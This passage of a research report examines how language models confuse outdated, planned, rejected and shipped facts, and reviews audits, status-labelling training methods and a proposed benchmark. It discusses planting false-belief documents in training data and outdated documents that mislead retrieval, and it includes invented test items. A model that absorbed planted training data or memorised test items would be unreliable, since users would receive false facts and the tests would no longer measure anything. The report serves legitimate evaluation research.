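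Assistants may also present advice as law. A search about Pennsylvania lawyers and AI produced a Google AI Overview that listed "mandatory disclosure" of generative AI in court filings as a key development. Above the Law's *Google’s AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026) reports that this is wrong. In a state-by-state guide to AI rules for lawyers, the entry for *Pennsylvania* lists a joint opinion that the state and Philadelphia bar associations issued in May 2024, and describes it as advisory. The Overview may have presented this opinion as a binding rule, but that is a guess, and without it the cause of the error is as unclear as in the Soundslice case.

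### Assistants on their own makers' products

An assistant can be unreliable even about the product it is part of, because its knowledge cutoff falls before its own release. Unless the developer supplies current information in the prompt, it has to guess or rely on what it learned about earlier versions.

OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* warns that ChatGPT may respond as though a feature is unavailable when it should be available. For example, it may say "I don't currently have access to memory", the feature that saves notes between conversations. ChatGPT can't inspect the systems it runs on, so it says this without having checked. OpenAI advises users to ask ChatGPT to do a task, such as saving a note, instead of asking whether it can. Like running the code, this tests the actual system instead of relying on the model's description of it.

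The page also suggests correcting a mistaken denial by typing "You now have access to memory." That may well work, but the model would be relying on the user's assertion. In an account without the feature, the same message might lead the model to claim prematurely that it has memory.

Even an assistant with an up-to-date manual would need to know who was asking to say what is available to them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 describe a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that users can select "as it reaches your account", depending on their plan, region and workspace settings. On 21 October, OpenAI began accepting the Vietnamese payment service MoMo, but only for subscriptions bought on its website. Two customers in the same city on the same day could therefore need different answers to "Can I pay with MoMo?", depending on where they subscribe. Correct answers about the charting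 library in the software tests also depended on the version, but a programmer can look up which version is installed, while a customer may not know that a feature is being released in stages.

Businesses also use chatbots to answer questions about their own policies, and mistakes can cost money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making companies bear the cost when chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) discusses the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay the difference.

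*Moffatt* is good evidence that a false statement about a policy has consequences, but poor evidence about language models. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal only had to compare the chatbot's answer with the policy, not find out where the answer came from, so the ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot had repeated an old rule or made one up.

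### From cases to rates

We know about all these cases because someone noticed an error and wrote about it, whereas correct answers don't get reported. Futurism's article on 20 Overviews, for example, doesn't give the number of searches that produced a sensible answer. The AI Incident Database's *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) lists Soundslice as an incident based on a single report, Holovaty's post, which he wrote after looking into his error logs. Holovaty doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, so nobody can rerun his test on the same model or tell whether a later one fixed the problem.

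An audit avoids the selection problem by choosing the questions first and grading every answer. The largest relevant audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that had come from audiences. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

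The study lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems, but its headline results don't include a separate rate for it. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the web page presenting the findings, states that a fifth of answers had major accuracy issues "such as hallucinated and/or outdated information". This 20% includes other major accuracy issues, so it isn't the rate of outdated answers. It isn't a reliable upper limit on that rate either, because journalists could rate an outdated detail as a minor issue.

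The examples are more informative about status. Several weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current pope, including Copilot, whose answer also gave the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The sentence was true when the BBC published it, but Copilot kept the present tense. Gemini and ChatGPT each described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility months after he had taken office. Gemini did this while citing a White House page with the correct information, so these errors didn't all come from missing documents.

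The assistants also misstated the law. Perplexity, for example, claimed that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when it neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Most of the audit's examples are old facts presented as current. Announced products and rejected proposals hardly appear, so the audit is much better evidence about outdated claims than about premature ones.

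The BBC had run a smaller study six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The change in accuracy is small enough that it could be chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants, which may have hidden part of the improvement. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a repeat in 2026.

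The consumer organisation Which? found both kinds of mistake when it tested assistants on money questions. ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists, and recommended a savings product that never existed. An up-to-date list of closed services would prevent the first error but not the second.

More recently, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers answers to 22 of these questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy, and several models described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also assessed whether a model recognised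 that its information might be out of date, which a true-or-false grade would miss.

Asking the same question every day also showed that the answer could change. An auditor who asked only once could mistake a chance correct answer for a fix, or a chance error for one the model always makes.

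## Training methods that attach status, source or date

Auditors can show that an assistant gets statuses wrong, but only its developer can change how it learns them. Slocum and colleagues tested the obvious change, putting a notice on every document, and found that it had little effect when a claim was plausible. Other researchers have tried tags whose reliability a model can learn, edits to the training signal, and labels that give a text's source or date. Hardly any of them measured reality status, so applying their results to it requires some inference.

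### Tags that predict what is reliable

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn from experience which labels to trust. The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases. They then finetuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on questions about the aliases and on one-line definitions of who each alias was. Every definition began with a tag, a random string that had no meaning before the training. The example below uses readable tags instead.

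| Stage | Definition | Related question in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GOOD: xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | BAD: abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK |
| 2 | GOOD: bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | BAD: qwe is Curie | None |

In stage 1, definitions tagged GOOD always matched the answers elsewhere in the data, and those tagged BAD never did. Stage 2 contained only new definitions. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, counting an answer as correct if it matched the definition. A model that ignored the tags would have scored equally well on aliases whose definitions were tagged GOOD and those whose definitions were tagged BAD.

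The model did better on the aliases tagged GOOD. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant" and plot it without stating its size. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly who an alias was. Nothing in stage 2 rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so stage 1 must have changed how it learned from later text. They call this *implicit meta-learning*.

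When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions tagged GOOD than on true ones tagged BAD, but it did not use the tag when it was right only half the time. A model that had learned to rely on a company's announcements might therefore also absorb the few that were never carried out.

Within the Pythia family, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. Part of the reason may be that a model needs information about who Socrates was to detect that a definition doesn't fit. But the effect also appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on definitions that assigned numbers to aliases ("xyz 42") and questions about whether an alias's number was in a list.

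The effect also weakened with larger batches, meaning more examples processed between updates to the model's weights. It practically vanished when each update used almost the whole dataset, possibly because small batches favour weights for which different examples produce similar updates. But overall accuracy also fell with larger batches, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

These results seem to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that it made no difference to a model's beliefs whether documents cited prestigious sources, invented ones or none. But the set-ups differ in two ways. The training data showed how reliable each tag was, while the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents could matter only through what the model had learned about them in pretraining. The amounts of text were also very different. A slight bias in how much a model learns from each example could determine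 whether it picks up a one-line definition, yet make no visible difference after 40,000 documents that all assert the same thing.

A model can also learn less from a text without learning the text's status. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect which tag an alias's definition had carried. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, but with the word order used in the main experiment it did no better than chance. So the tag affected how much the model absorbed, but apparently left no record that the model could use in an answer. If "Rejected" worked like this, a model would know less about the `-L` option in PEP 690 and would recommend it less often, but it still couldn't tell a user that Python's Steering Council had rejected the option.

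### Editing the training signal

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, leaves the documents unlabelled and alters the adjustments they cause. In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more probable. Penman adds a correction to it:

new weights = optimiser(old weights, g + r)

Here g is the ordinary gradient and r is the correction. A separate module of small neural networks computes r from g, the model's activations, and what the model has already learned from the documents. Penman used Qwen3-8B and *LoRA*, a common method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

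Training the module takes one loop inside another:

1. The original model, acting as a teacher, answers questions about an invented subject. Its prompt includes a description of the subject, the relevant true facts and a statement that the material is fictional.
2. In the inner loop, a student version of the model trains on documents about the subject for 20 steps. The documents have no fiction notice, and the module corrects every gradient.
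3. The student answers the same questions with neither the documents nor the statement in its prompt.
4. The outer loop adjusts the module, not the student, so that the next student's answers will be closer to the teacher's.

The process repeats over about 4,000 subjects, and some students train for up to 300 steps. The outer loop minimises this loss:

loss = KL(claim questions) + KL(unrelated questions)

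Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the teacher's. The second term keeps the student close to the original model on everything else, so that it doesn't start calling real things fictional.

Penman then freezes the module and trains new students through it on documents that were not used to train the module. Models trained on documents with fiction notices at the top and bottom flagged the content as fictional about 9% of the time. Models trained with the module and no notices did so about 91% of the time.

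The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the content as false. Two scenarios used about 10,000 documents each. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist in Portland. The other two scenarios covered 24 invented novelists and 50 assorted inventions, with a few short documents for each.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Assorted |
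|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with fiction notices | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Module, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Module, "planted by Redwood Research" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | Not run | Not run |

The scores for the "fictional" module average 88%, so the 91% figure seems to combine scores from both modules. An appendix gives slightly different figures for Sheeran, 90% for both the "fictional" module and in-context distillation. Neither discrepancy affects the main result, because the notices had almost no effect and the module had a large one.

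The module labelled "planted by Redwood Research" is the more interesting one for reality status. Its teacher described the documents as test material that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted in the training data. Among answers that rejected the claim, 79% named this source on the dentist questions and 10% did on the more varied Sheeran questions. The model never mentioned Redwood on neutral questions. It had evidently learned where the documents came from and mentioned this mainly when asked whether the content was real. Similarly, a model with a useful memory of a roadmap would mention that its source was a roadmap mainly when asked whether a feature had shipped.

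The scores don't show how much of the content the students learned. A model that had learned nothing about Sheeran's supposed medal would also deny it, and a model that generally calls unfamiliar names fictional would score well on the invented people. Such a model would also deny that new products exist, because their names are unfamiliar too. Penman checked for side effects using real facts and found little damage, but asking about an invented dentist who appears in none of the documents would be a better control.

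The evidence is also limited to one author's work on one eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. Penman scored each long scenario on five questions, asked repeatedly during training, and used Qwen3-8B itself to grade the answers in the short scenarios. Penman warns that the module may have no effect if the student's learning rate is lower than the one used to train the module, although the long runs used a rate ten times lower and still worked.

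Each module also works with only one model, one LoRA configuration and one message, and training it takes about 190 GPU-hours (12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips). The message "fictional" can be the same for every document, but a status comes with details that vary, such as "planned as of April 2025" or "removed in version 3". A developer would therefore need a module that accepts the status as an input, which Penman leaves to future work.

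### In-context distillation

*In-context distillation* did at least as well as the "fictional" module in both scenarios where Penman tried it, and it is much simpler. A teacher model sees the label in its prompt and answers questions about the documents. The student trains on the documents and, at the same time, on matching the teacher's answers without seeing the label:

loss = document loss + β × KL(teacher's answers)

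The number β sets how much the answers count. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 worked about equally well.

This method's success fits the earlier explanation for why notices fail, because matching the teacher trains the student to answer without the label.

For PEP 690, the teacher would read the specification with its "Rejected" banner and answer questions such as "How do I turn on lazy imports in Python 3.12?" The student would learn to reply that the proposal was rejected. Models are fairly good at using a marker in the prompt, so the teacher would usually be right. The student would also learn the teacher's mistakes.

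The drawback is that every subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman estimated that the 74 novelists and assorted inventions would have required about 1,000 questions, and didn't run the method on them. Writing the questions is probably easier than training a module for a company with a few dozen cancelled features, but the module would have the advantage for millions of web pages if it worked at that scale.

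### Labels for the source

A developer usually knows where a document came from, even when nobody has checked its status. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's domain name above each document for the first 90% of pretraining. The model received the name as input but wasn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

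The main benefit was that the model needed less training data. With 1.6 billion parameters, it averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion to reach the same score. Users could also steer the model somewhat by putting a site's name in the prompt. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. Scrambled names worked as well as real ones, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the names help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

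None of the ten tests measures reality status, and a source is only a rough guide to it. Python's proposals and its manual are on sites with different names, so this kind of training might help a model separate the two. But the rejected PEP 690 and the implemented PEP 810 are on the same site, so the site's name can't distinguish them.

A label could give the status itself. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label, again using general tests. Full web addresses and detailed quality scores let a model match an ordinary model with 60 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, but a quality score with only three levels gave no speed-up. A status label would also have only a few values, so it might not speed up training, though it could still affect what the model learns about status.

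Two details of their method would be useful for status labels. When a document was too long for one training sequence, they repeated the label on every piece, so every part of a specification would carry its status banner. They also tried putting labels at the end and training the model to predict them. A model trained this way on PEP 690 would have to produce the word "Rejected" after reading the specification, whereas Gao and colleagues' model never had to produce a label.

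Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were reading. They caught up when the prompt was longer. People's questions to assistants are often short and never come with a training label.

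### An identifier after every sentence

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, wanted a model to name the training document behind each answer. They gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier and trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on them. They then used half of the documents to teach it to cite identifiers and the other half to test it.

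An identifier that appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly, probably because it became associated with the whole document, while questions are about individual facts. A status banner has the same weakness. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47% of the questions it had answered correctly. The model also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers.

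Repeating the identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. In an alternative that added less text, the identifier appeared once, at the end, and the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. Both approaches also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

Khalifa and colleagues didn't measure status, but identifiers, unlike the other labels, would let a program look up the cited document in a database and add its current status to the answer. When a planned feature shipped, someone would update the database without changing the model. At 47% accuracy, the program would often fetch the wrong record, and the experiment used far simpler documents than a real roadmap.

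### Labels for the date

Dates are easier to collect than statuses, and many status errors are errors about time. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied what models learn from date labels. They generated records covering 2000 to 2024 for 25,000 invented people, whose employers and other details changed over the years. In some versions of the data, every record began with the year, as in "In 2010". They trained small models on the records in either chronological or random order.

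Models trained on dated records in random order could answer questions about any year, but models trained on the same records in chronological order did well only on the most recent period, despite the dates.

Zhao and Zhu explain this by how much the year helps with prediction:

R = lowest possible loss without the year − lowest possible loss with the year

In the charting library example, half the documents in a batch might describe version 1, where `draw_line` exists, and half version 3, where it doesn't. A model that ignores the version can do no better than predict a 50% chance that the function exists, which gives a loss of about 0.69. A model that uses the version can reach zero loss, so R is about 0.69. If the whole batch is about version 1, both losses can be zero without the label, so R is zero and using the label doesn't lower the loss. In chronological training, R was close to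 zero because a person's records from neighbouring years were mostly the same.

Developers who use status labels would therefore need to train on documents that give the same thing different statuses, such as a proposal, release notes and a removal notice. If the documents all agree, the model can't learn anything from the labels.

Some researchers train separate models for separate periods instead of labelling the text. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question dated June 2020, the system switches off every model whose slice ends later, including the one for 2019 and 2020. On questions whose wrong options included answers from the past and the future, the system reduced errors that used future knowledge by up to 15%. This test comes closer to measuring reality status than those in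 the other pretraining studies. But switching off the later models also leaves the system's knowledge up to two years out of date, and a text from 2018 can still describe a feature planned for 2021 as if it existed.

*DatedGPT* (2026) takes the separation further, with twelve models whose training data ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. Pretraining each one took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The models are meant to keep later knowledge out of predictions about the past, but they would also be useful for studying whether models distinguish plans from products. A researcher could ask each model about the same product and see at which cutoff year the answer changes from "planned" to "released", and whether it changes too early.

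### Putting the status in every sentence

If a marker works better when it is close to each fact, developers could rewrite documents so that every sentence states the status of what it describes. This proposal is untested. The table shows how it might work, starting with a sentence from Unity's roadmap entry for Muse Behavior.

| Status | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | "developers can describe desired behaviors or actions in natural language" | As of April 2025, Unity planned to let developers describe desired behaviors or actions in natural language. |
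| Rejected | Start Python with `-L` to switch on lazy imports. | Under PEP 690, which Python rejected in 2022, programmers would have started Python with `-L` to switch on lazy imports. |
| Removed | Call `draw_line` to draw a line. | In versions 1 and 2 of the library, programmers could call `draw_line` to draw a line. Version 3 removed it. |

The rewritten sentences keep their status when someone copies them, and their past tense keeps them true whatever happened to the feature.

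Training should also benefit, because the model has to predict the words "planned to let" and "would have started" along with the content. Varying the wording of the rewrites would make them less predictable than a repeated notice.

However, a rewritten sentence still puts Python, `-L` and lazy imports close together, and a model might learn that association better than the word "rejected", as with the word "not". An experiment could train separate models on the original page, the page with a label on every passage, and the rewritten page, then ask each model how to turn on lazy imports.

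Rewriting also requires determining each status correctly, and for a large collection another language model would have to do that. If that model misclassified an offer as a completed sale, it would replace a vague sentence with a false one and remove the evidence of its mistake. Developers should probably keep some original pages in the training data too, since a model has to learn how real banners relate to the text below them.

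### What the methods need, and what happens when a status changes

The methods differ in what a developer has to know before training and in what happens to the content.

| Method | Must someone know the status at training time? | Can it be updated later? | Does the model still learn the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability tags | Yes, or at least how reliable the source is | With more training | Less of it when the tag signals unreliability |
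| Gradient-editing module | Yes, to choose the documents and the message | With more training; untested | Probably, but the scores don't measure it |
| In-context distillation | Yes, to instruct the teacher | With new teacher answers and more training | Probably, with the same doubt |
| Source label | No | With more training | Yes |
| Identifier after every sentence | No | Possibly in an outside database; untested | Yes |
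| Date label | No, only the date | With more training | Yes, if the order is mixed |
| Separate models by period | No, only the date | By adding a model for the new period | Yes, within each period |
| Rewritten sentences | Yes | With newer documents and more training | Untested |

Most of these methods rely on further training when a status changes. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such training on six open models, using web pages collected after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and their average scores on general tests barely changed.

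The averages combine substantial gains and losses. On true-or-false questions about later events, the model that gained most corrected 25% of its answers but got wrong another 13% that it had previously got right. Newer web data also repeats old pages. Only about 30% to 40% of the addresses in each collection were new, so a model would see a function's removal notice alongside another copy of the old tutorials.

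Training on newer data can also change which year a model treats as the present without showing what happened to old plans. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* estimates that year from the verb tense a model favors after phrases such as "In 2025 there". Across 13 models, the estimate was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average, and it moved when a later stage of training used different data. A model might therefore treat 2025 as the past but have no information about whether a product planned for that year was released.

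Zhao and Zhu found that the best training for remembering history isn't the best for learning updated facts. Models trained on data in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact than those trained on data in random order. Zhao and Zhu also propose organising the data so that models keep stable historical facts while recent ones remain easy to update.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tested whether a model can store both an old and a new fact in its weights and choose between them by date. For example, a user prefers Boston and later switches to Seattle. Given a question and a numerical clock signal, the model should answer "Boston" for times before the change and "Seattle" for times after.

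One version of the system recalled 92 of 100 facts, so storing them was not the problem. In another test, with 100 pairs of old and new facts, the system usually gave the right fact a higher probability at times used in training. But the main test required written answers at an interval after the update that training had left out, and the system got both answers right for none of 62 pairs. The same base model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 with a search system that supplied four dated records.

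## How a direct test of status tracking could be built

Developers need a test that measures reality status to tell which of these training methods preserves it. A search found no benchmark that scores proposed, planned, rejected, deprecated, removed and shipped things together. The two-part test described here borrows heavily from narrower tests, but nobody has run it.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

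Most of the narrower benchmarks cover changes that have already happened. Ashik and colleagues collected deprecations, removals, modifications and additions, but no features that were only proposed. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models call library functions correctly, with and without a comment naming the version. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* covers seven ways one legal act can affect another, including repealing it, correcting it and extending its validity.

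In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) assembled 317 "knowledge reversals" from medicine, law, software and platform policy. Each pairs an answer that used to be right with the one that is right now. The set is therefore well suited to measuring outdated claims, but it contains nothing that is still only planned.

The benchmark in *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for premature claims. It tests whether models can find errors in statements about a document, and one method for creating those errors turns a forecast into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". But the benchmark scores these errors together with others made by swapping relations, so the results don't include a separate rate for premature claims.

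### Part one: items with a dated official record

The first part would test existing models on real things whose status an official body has recorded. Python's proposals would supply items that are proposed, planned or rejected, and software release notes would supply deprecations and removals. Android's developer tools include a file that lists the version in which each function was added, deprecated or removed. For example, an excerpt in *Towards Understanding Android APIs* (2026) shows that one form of the function `stopForeground` was added in version 5 of Android's programming interface and deprecated in version 33.

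Web standards also have official stages, such as Working Draft and Recommendation. Browsers often support a feature before its standard is final, so the test's writers would have to specify whether a question is about the standard or a browser.

Bills need the most care in an answer key. The dataset *gps bench ai bills* contains 984 bills, laws and other instruments on AI. One field classifies 220 US federal bills as "active" although they died when their Congress adjourned, because it records the furthest stage a bill reached. An answer key built from that field would penalise a model for correctly answering that those bills are dead. Another field, `is_live`, records whether a measure is law or could still become law.

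Each item in the test should have a timeline instead of a single label. This is the timeline for the `lazy` keyword in Python:

| Date in the question | Correct status |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Proposed |
| 1 December 2025 | Accepted and planned for Python 3.15 |
| 1 November 2026 | Shipped |

Asking about several dates prevents a model from scoring well with a fixed answer, as was possible in the study of overruled cases. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* shows how to build such controls. It uses 48 internet standards that later ones replaced, and asks models to check answers that cite them. For each replacement, there are four answers to check:

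- One cites the old standard after its replacement, which is an error.
- One cites the new standard.
- One cites the old standard, but the question concerns a date before the replacement existed.
- One cites a different old standard, which a later document updated but did not replace.

The model should flag only the answer that contains the error. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever date the question was about. Without the questions about earlier dates, it would have seemed excellent at spotting replaced standards.

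### What the model gets to read

The test would ask each question under three conditions: closed-book, with the current source in the prompt, and with both the current source and an outdated one in the prompt. A model that copies whatever document it receives would do well under the second condition, so results there can't show whether a model checks a document's status.

Ahmed and colleagues found that this kind of copying is common. They gave models an outdated document on questions the models had answered correctly without one. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama models switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen models 37%. When the documents were up to date, the models followed them in 97% to 100% of trials.

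Putting a current source beside the outdated one should help but may not solve the problem. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored 70.8% with only the right sources and 64.6% with outdated distractors. The test should randomize the order of the two documents, in case a model relies on whichever comes last.

The test should also vary how clearly the outdated source is marked as outdated. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their reversals and gave models the same old document, with the question dated either before or after the advice stopped applying. Changing the date alone had a modest effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. A model that fails only when it has to work out the end date needs a different remedy from one that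 ignores a stated end date.

If no suitable old document survives, a language model can write one. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes instructions for this. The model must treat the document's date as the present and avoid wording such as "previously", so that the date is the only sign that the text is old.

Every question should also give the date on which the user is supposedly asking. Graders shouldn't infer the status a model assigns to a feature from verb tense alone. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports that four models favoured the past tense after phrases about particular events, even events that were still in the future. "The feature was released" could therefore reflect a preference for the past tense rather than the status the model assigns.

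### Questions that don't mention status

Direct questions would probably make models look better than they are in ordinary use. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names. The models answered as if a concept were real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

The same problem appears in engineering. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested models on physically impossible designs, such as beams carrying more than they could bear. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design, including some they had accepted when asked for a full set of calculations.

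Each item therefore needs at least three questions. For the rejected proposal to add an `-L` option to Python 3.12, they could be:

- Does Python 3.12 have an `-L` option for lazy imports?
- What does the `-L` option do to imports inside a `try` block in Python 3.12?
- Write a command that runs my program with lazy imports switched on in Python 3.12.

Python 3.12 has no such switch, so a correct response to the last request has to point this out. If the model writes a command instead, the researcher can run it.

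The reply format matters too. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes an experiment that added a status field to the reply, with a list of possible defects and a request for a reason. Claude Opus 5 rejected 18 flawed problems only when the field was present, and none only when it was absent. A form with a box for "planned" or "removed" would similarly prompt a model to consider status. Most questions should therefore allow a free-text answer, with the form as a separate condition to measure how much it helps.

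### Scoring 100 answers

Suppose a model answers direct questions about 100 items, 70 of which have shipped and are still current. The numbers are invented. Each row shows how the model classified items that share an actual status.

| Actual status | Items | "Shipped" | "Deprecated" | "Removed" | "Proposed" | "Planned" | "Rejected" | No clear status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 70 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
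| Deprecated | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Proposed | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Planned | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The model classified 76 items correctly, but it treated 6 of the 15 proposed, planned or rejected items as existing, so its rate of premature claims is 40%. It treated 6 of the 10 removed items as still available, so its rate of outdated claims is 60%. It denied the existence of only 3 of the 75 items that had shipped and were still available, so its rate of outdated denials is 4%. The three deprecated items it called "shipped" belong in a separate count because they still work.

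A test needs several measures to detect useless strategies, such as always answering "shipped" or always hedging by telling the user to check the latest documentation.

| Measure | Example model | Always "shipped" | Always hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 48% | 17% | 0% |
| Premature claims | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Outdated claims | 60% | 100% | 0% |
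| Outdated denials | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers that give a clear status | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Existence gap | 45 points | 0 points | 0 points |

The model that always answers "shipped" is only six points behind on overall accuracy, because most of the items have shipped. *Balanced accuracy*, which Bai and colleagues also use, avoids this by averaging the accuracy for each status. The model that always hedges has error rates of zero, so the share of answers that give a clear status must be reported alongside the error rates.

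The last row is the most useful single number:

existence gap = share of available things treated as available − share of unavailable things treated as available

For the example model, the gap is 70/75 − 12/25, or about 0.45. Both useless strategies score zero because they treat available and unavailable things alike. A model that is merely reluctant to answer would also score low. Jung and Gonen found that models that often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

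Hedging is sometimes right, though, such as when a feature shipped after the model's knowledge cutoff. These items should have their own table, and a model should get credit for giving the last known status and the cutoff date.

A real test would also need more items with the rarer statuses. The approximate margin of error for a rate p measured on n items is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 40% rate measured on 15 items has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. With 100 items, the margin falls to about 10 points. Measuring each of six statuses that precisely would take about 600 items in total. Asking several questions about each item wouldn't substitute for more items, because the answers about one item are likely to be right or wrong together.

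This requires a lot of checking, particularly for law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) suggests about 250 prompts as a realistic first release for a benchmark that would record each legal source's binding force, later treatment and effective date. A first version of the status test could reasonably cover only software, where programs can check many of the answers.

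### Part two: training on an invented library

The second part of the test would control the training data, as the experiments with documents labelled false did. Researchers would invent a software library, write documents about its features, train a model on the documents and then question it.

An invented library avoids conflicts with what the model has already learned. *CodeUpdateArena*, an earlier benchmark, used invented changes to real functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) criticises that benchmark as unrealistic and gives the example of a new `reverse` parameter for the NumPy function `argsort`. If a model trained on documents about that parameter fails to use it, it may not have learned from them, or it may be relying on the real `argsort`. Jung and Gonen made sure their invented terms were new by discarding any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.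 Researchers could check the invented library's name in the same way.

Suppose the library handles tables and has a function called `fold_rows`, which merges duplicate rows. The researchers would write the same description of `fold_rows` for each status, changing only the marker, and put the marker in different places:

| Position of the marker | Example for "planned" |
|---|---|
| Top of the document | "Status: planned for version 4", above a description in the present tense |
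| Top of every passage | The same line, repeated |
| Every sentence | "In version 4, `fold_rows` will merge duplicate rows." |
| Another document | A roadmap lists `fold_rows` for version 4, while the description has no label |

Shipped features need labels too, such as "Status: available since version 2". Otherwise, a model could learn that any label means the feature doesn't exist.

The researchers would train six copies of the model and rotate the statuses across the copies, so that `fold_rows` is proposed in one copy's documents, planned in another's and shipped in a third's. If the copies treat `fold_rows` differently, its name and purpose can't be the reason.

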